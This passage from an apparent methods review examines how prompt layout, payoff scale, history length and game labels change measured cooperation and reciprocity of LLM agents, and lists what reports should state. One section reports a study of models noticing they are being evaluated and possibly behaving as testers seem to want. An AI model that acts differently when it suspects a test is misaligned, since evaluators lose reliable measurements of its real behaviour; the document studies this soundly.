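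Each model's sensitivity to scale also differed about twofold between languages, and four of the five models were most sensitive in English. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts described the payoffs as penalties and then asked the agent to maximise its reward, so some of the difference may come from that contradiction rather than from language.

The prediction of zero effect assumes that the agent cares only about the stated penalties, as Han and colleagues point out. Some reciprocal players, by contrast, should respond to the scale of the payoffs. Fehr and Schmidt's inequality-averse player shouldn't, because every term in its formula grows in proportion to the payoffs. Rabin's player becomes more willing to return cooperation when the payoffs shrink. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's player becomes less willing, because their reciprocity term multiplies two payoff differences and so shrinks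 a hundredfold when payoffs shrink tenfold. The reciprocal agent in the earlier worked example scored 4.5 for returning cooperation and 3.5 for defecting. With all payoffs divided by ten, it would score 0.315 for returning cooperation and 0.485 for defecting, so it would defect.

A stable disposition could therefore produce a steady drift with scale, but it explains Claude's results poorly, because Claude's cooperation dipped at intermediate fractions and then recovered. The largest changes came at or below the original scale, which fits Han and colleagues' suggestion that models process fractional payoffs differently because such payoffs are rare in text. They also suggest that models may have learned a distorted version of how people react to high stakes. A cleaner test would keep the stakes identical by changing the unit along with the number, from 3 dollars to 300 cents, so that every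 theory of reciprocity would predict no change.

### The same persona as prose, a list or a table

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, kept the payoffs fixed and varied the prompt. They described a persona in prose, in a bulleted list and in a table: a strategic player who wants the highest long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit and stays competitive. In separate tests, they reworded the game's instructions and changed how the prompt displayed earlier rounds. In each condition, two copies of a model played a ten-round game 30 times. The figures are percentage-point changes in the cooperation rate.

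| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona: prose to list | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Persona: prose to table | −1.2 | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| Instructions: standard to moral | +19.3 | +0.8 | −9.0 | +2.2 |
| Instructions: standard to risk | +4.7 | +3.3 | −7.5 | −6.7 |
| History: table to narrative | −6.2 | +0.2 | +9.0 | +0.5 |

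GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds when the persona was written as prose and 23.0% when it was written as a list. Layout probably explains most of this drop, because GPT-5.2 cooperated about as much with the table as with the prose, and the table uses almost the same words as the list. The list's wording differs slightly from the prose, since it gives competitiveness a separate line. Gemini responded similarly to the list and the table, so a small difference in wording could explain its drop.

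The other rows are weaker tests of invariance. The moral version renames defection as exploitation, which a reader might reasonably take into account. The risk version calls cooperation the safer option, although a cooperator can get 0 and a defector never gets less than 1. None of Gemini's changes in the last three rows is statistically significant.

The persona's layout mattered less when the partner followed a script. Against four scripted partners, changing the persona from prose to the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27.1 points, about a third of the change against a copy of itself. Claude and Gemini also changed less against scripted partners, while DeepSeek changed more. When two agents respond to each other, one early defection can lead to a long run of defections, so games between copies may exaggerate how much a prompt changes the agent's own rule. Part of the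 gap may also arise because agents already cooperate little with a partner that always defects, so a change in layout can't lower their cooperation much.

The team's position paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, reports that GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the prose when its partner always cooperated. This is the full difference between exploiting such a partner in every round and never exploiting it. A researcher who had tried only one layout would have called the model ruthless or kind, depending on which one it was.

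These are all cooperation rates, whereas a reciprocity score is the difference between two such rates. Suppose an agent cooperates 90% of the time after cooperation and 40% after defection, and a new layout lowers these rates to 60% and 10%. The agent cooperates much less, but its score is 50 points in both cases. The score changes when a rewrite shifts the two rates by different amounts. In the study by Lu and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 96 points under the adapted instructions but at most 5 under the original ones, because with the original instructions it cooperated after almost every defection. By contrast, the one-sentence reminder that Jung and colleagues gave Qwen3 hardly changed its response to betrayal.

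### Longer histories

An experimenter also has to decide how many past rounds the agent can see. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, varied this from 0 to 80 rounds in games of up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round after each one. Two or three copies of the same model played a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game or a traveller's dilemma, in which each player names a claim and the highest claim counts as cooperation. The seven models were all open-weight. In the main experiments, the prompts asked for written reasoning and told the agents to aim for long-term reward. These are some of the cooperation rates from those experiments, in percent:

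| Model and game | 0 rounds visible | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 92.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods game | 2.9 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0.2 | 50.8 | 32.8 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trust game | 5.3 | 98.0 | 90.2 | 98.3 |

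Cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, by 3 to 85 points, when the model could see 80 past rounds instead of 2. The same model could be unaffected in one game and cooperate far less in another, so a score measured with a short history may not describe an agent that keeps a long record of past interactions.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the length or the content of the history was responsible by keeping 80 rounds visible in the trust game but replacing 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the content matters. This fits reciprocity, since an agent that remembers more betrayals has more to retaliate for, but it also fits copying, since a long record of defections contains many to repeat. Since the invented rounds changed both players' moves, an agent that continues its own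 past behaviour would also return to cooperating. Replacing only the partner's moves would rule out that last explanation.

Written reasoning often made the decline worse. In the trust game with 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time without reasoning and 6.9% of the time with it. Reasoning hurt Llama more in this game than in any other. The decline can also occur without reasoning. In the same game, GPT-OSS-120B's earnings without reasoning fell from 9.91 to 4.38 as the history grew from 2 to 80 rounds, where full cooperation earns 10 and no cooperation earns about 4.

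Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose to at least 95.9% in all four games. They had selected the examples for their reasoning, not for their final choices, but 98% ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate whatever happens. When every agent cooperates almost all the time, there are too few defections to show whether any agent would respond to one.

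### Recognising the game and the test

Wording can also reveal to the agent which game it is playing. Ye and colleagues' standard instructions name the prisoner's dilemma. Han and colleagues called the moves Option A and Option B, but their interrogation story still reveals the game. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* avoided both the name and any mention of prison.

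*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) disguised the game step by step for four models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing a hint about the selfish solution, using a neutral task description and rescaling the payoffs made little difference. As long as the moves were called Cooperate and Defect, the larger models always or almost always cooperated. When the labels became Circle and Square, all four models switched to an erratic mixture of the two moves. The original labels may have helped the models recognise the game, or the models may have responded to the approving sense of "cooperate". Using the same two labels in an unfamiliar game would help separate these explanations.

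A model that recognizes the repeated prisoner's dilemma can get an inflated score for conditional cooperation, because texts about the game often praise tit-for-tat. If the model follows this advice, it will answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, even if it would treat a customer or supplier quite differently. Recognizing the one-shot game can lower the score, because texts about that version usually recommend defection.

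When a prompt looks like a test, a model may behave as the tester seems to want. A prompt that describes a kind partner, or asks how much the model would contribute at each level of the others' contributions, makes the purpose fairly easy to guess. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) counted how often models mentioned an evaluation, simulation or artificial scenario in their reasoning or stated rationale during cooperation experiments. GLM 5.3 did so in 19% of ordinary responses and in 46% when the prompt said it was being evaluated. For Claude Fable 5.1, the figures were 4% and 29%. GPT 5.6 Sol did so in only 4 of 400 responses.

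The rates of awareness are probably higher than those measured, since even models that had just read that they were in an evaluation often didn't mention it. Differences between models are also hard to interpret, because GLM's full reasoning was visible but only a summary of Claude's was. And a model can mention a test without changing its choice. An experimenter could measure the effect on reciprocity by announcing an evaluation in half of the prompts for each treatment. If the agent responds more strongly to kindness or harm in the prompts with the announcement, some of its score in ordinary prompts may come from a suspicion of being tested that it didn't mention.

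### What a report should state

Someone who reads that an agent has a reciprocity score of 0.5 needs to know at least the following:

- The exact model version, its temperature and whether it reasoned before answering.
- The full prompt, including the persona, the layout, the names of the moves and the number of past rounds shown.
- The payoffs with their units, and the language. If there are translations, someone should check that they all state the same goal.
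- The number of answers per treatment, and the number of models and wordings behind any general claim.
- The share of unreadable replies in each treatment, and what the program did with them. Han and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both counted them as defections once retries had failed. If 2% of replies are unreadable after cooperation and 12% after defection, an agent that always cooperates will appear to have a reciprocity score of 0.10.
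- The result of every control treatment, as well as the difference between treatments.
- The score under at least one change that shouldn't matter, such as new labels or cents in place of dollars.

Before comparing a score under two prompts, the researcher should decide how much change in the score is acceptable, as *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* recommends. A change that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the score is stable, because a small sample can miss a large shift. The comparison uses four cooperation rates, two for each prompt. With n independent answers per rate, the standard error of the change in the score is at most 1/√n. A hundred answers per rate could therefore leave a 95% interval of about ±0.20, and narrowing it to ±0.10 could take about 385 per rate.
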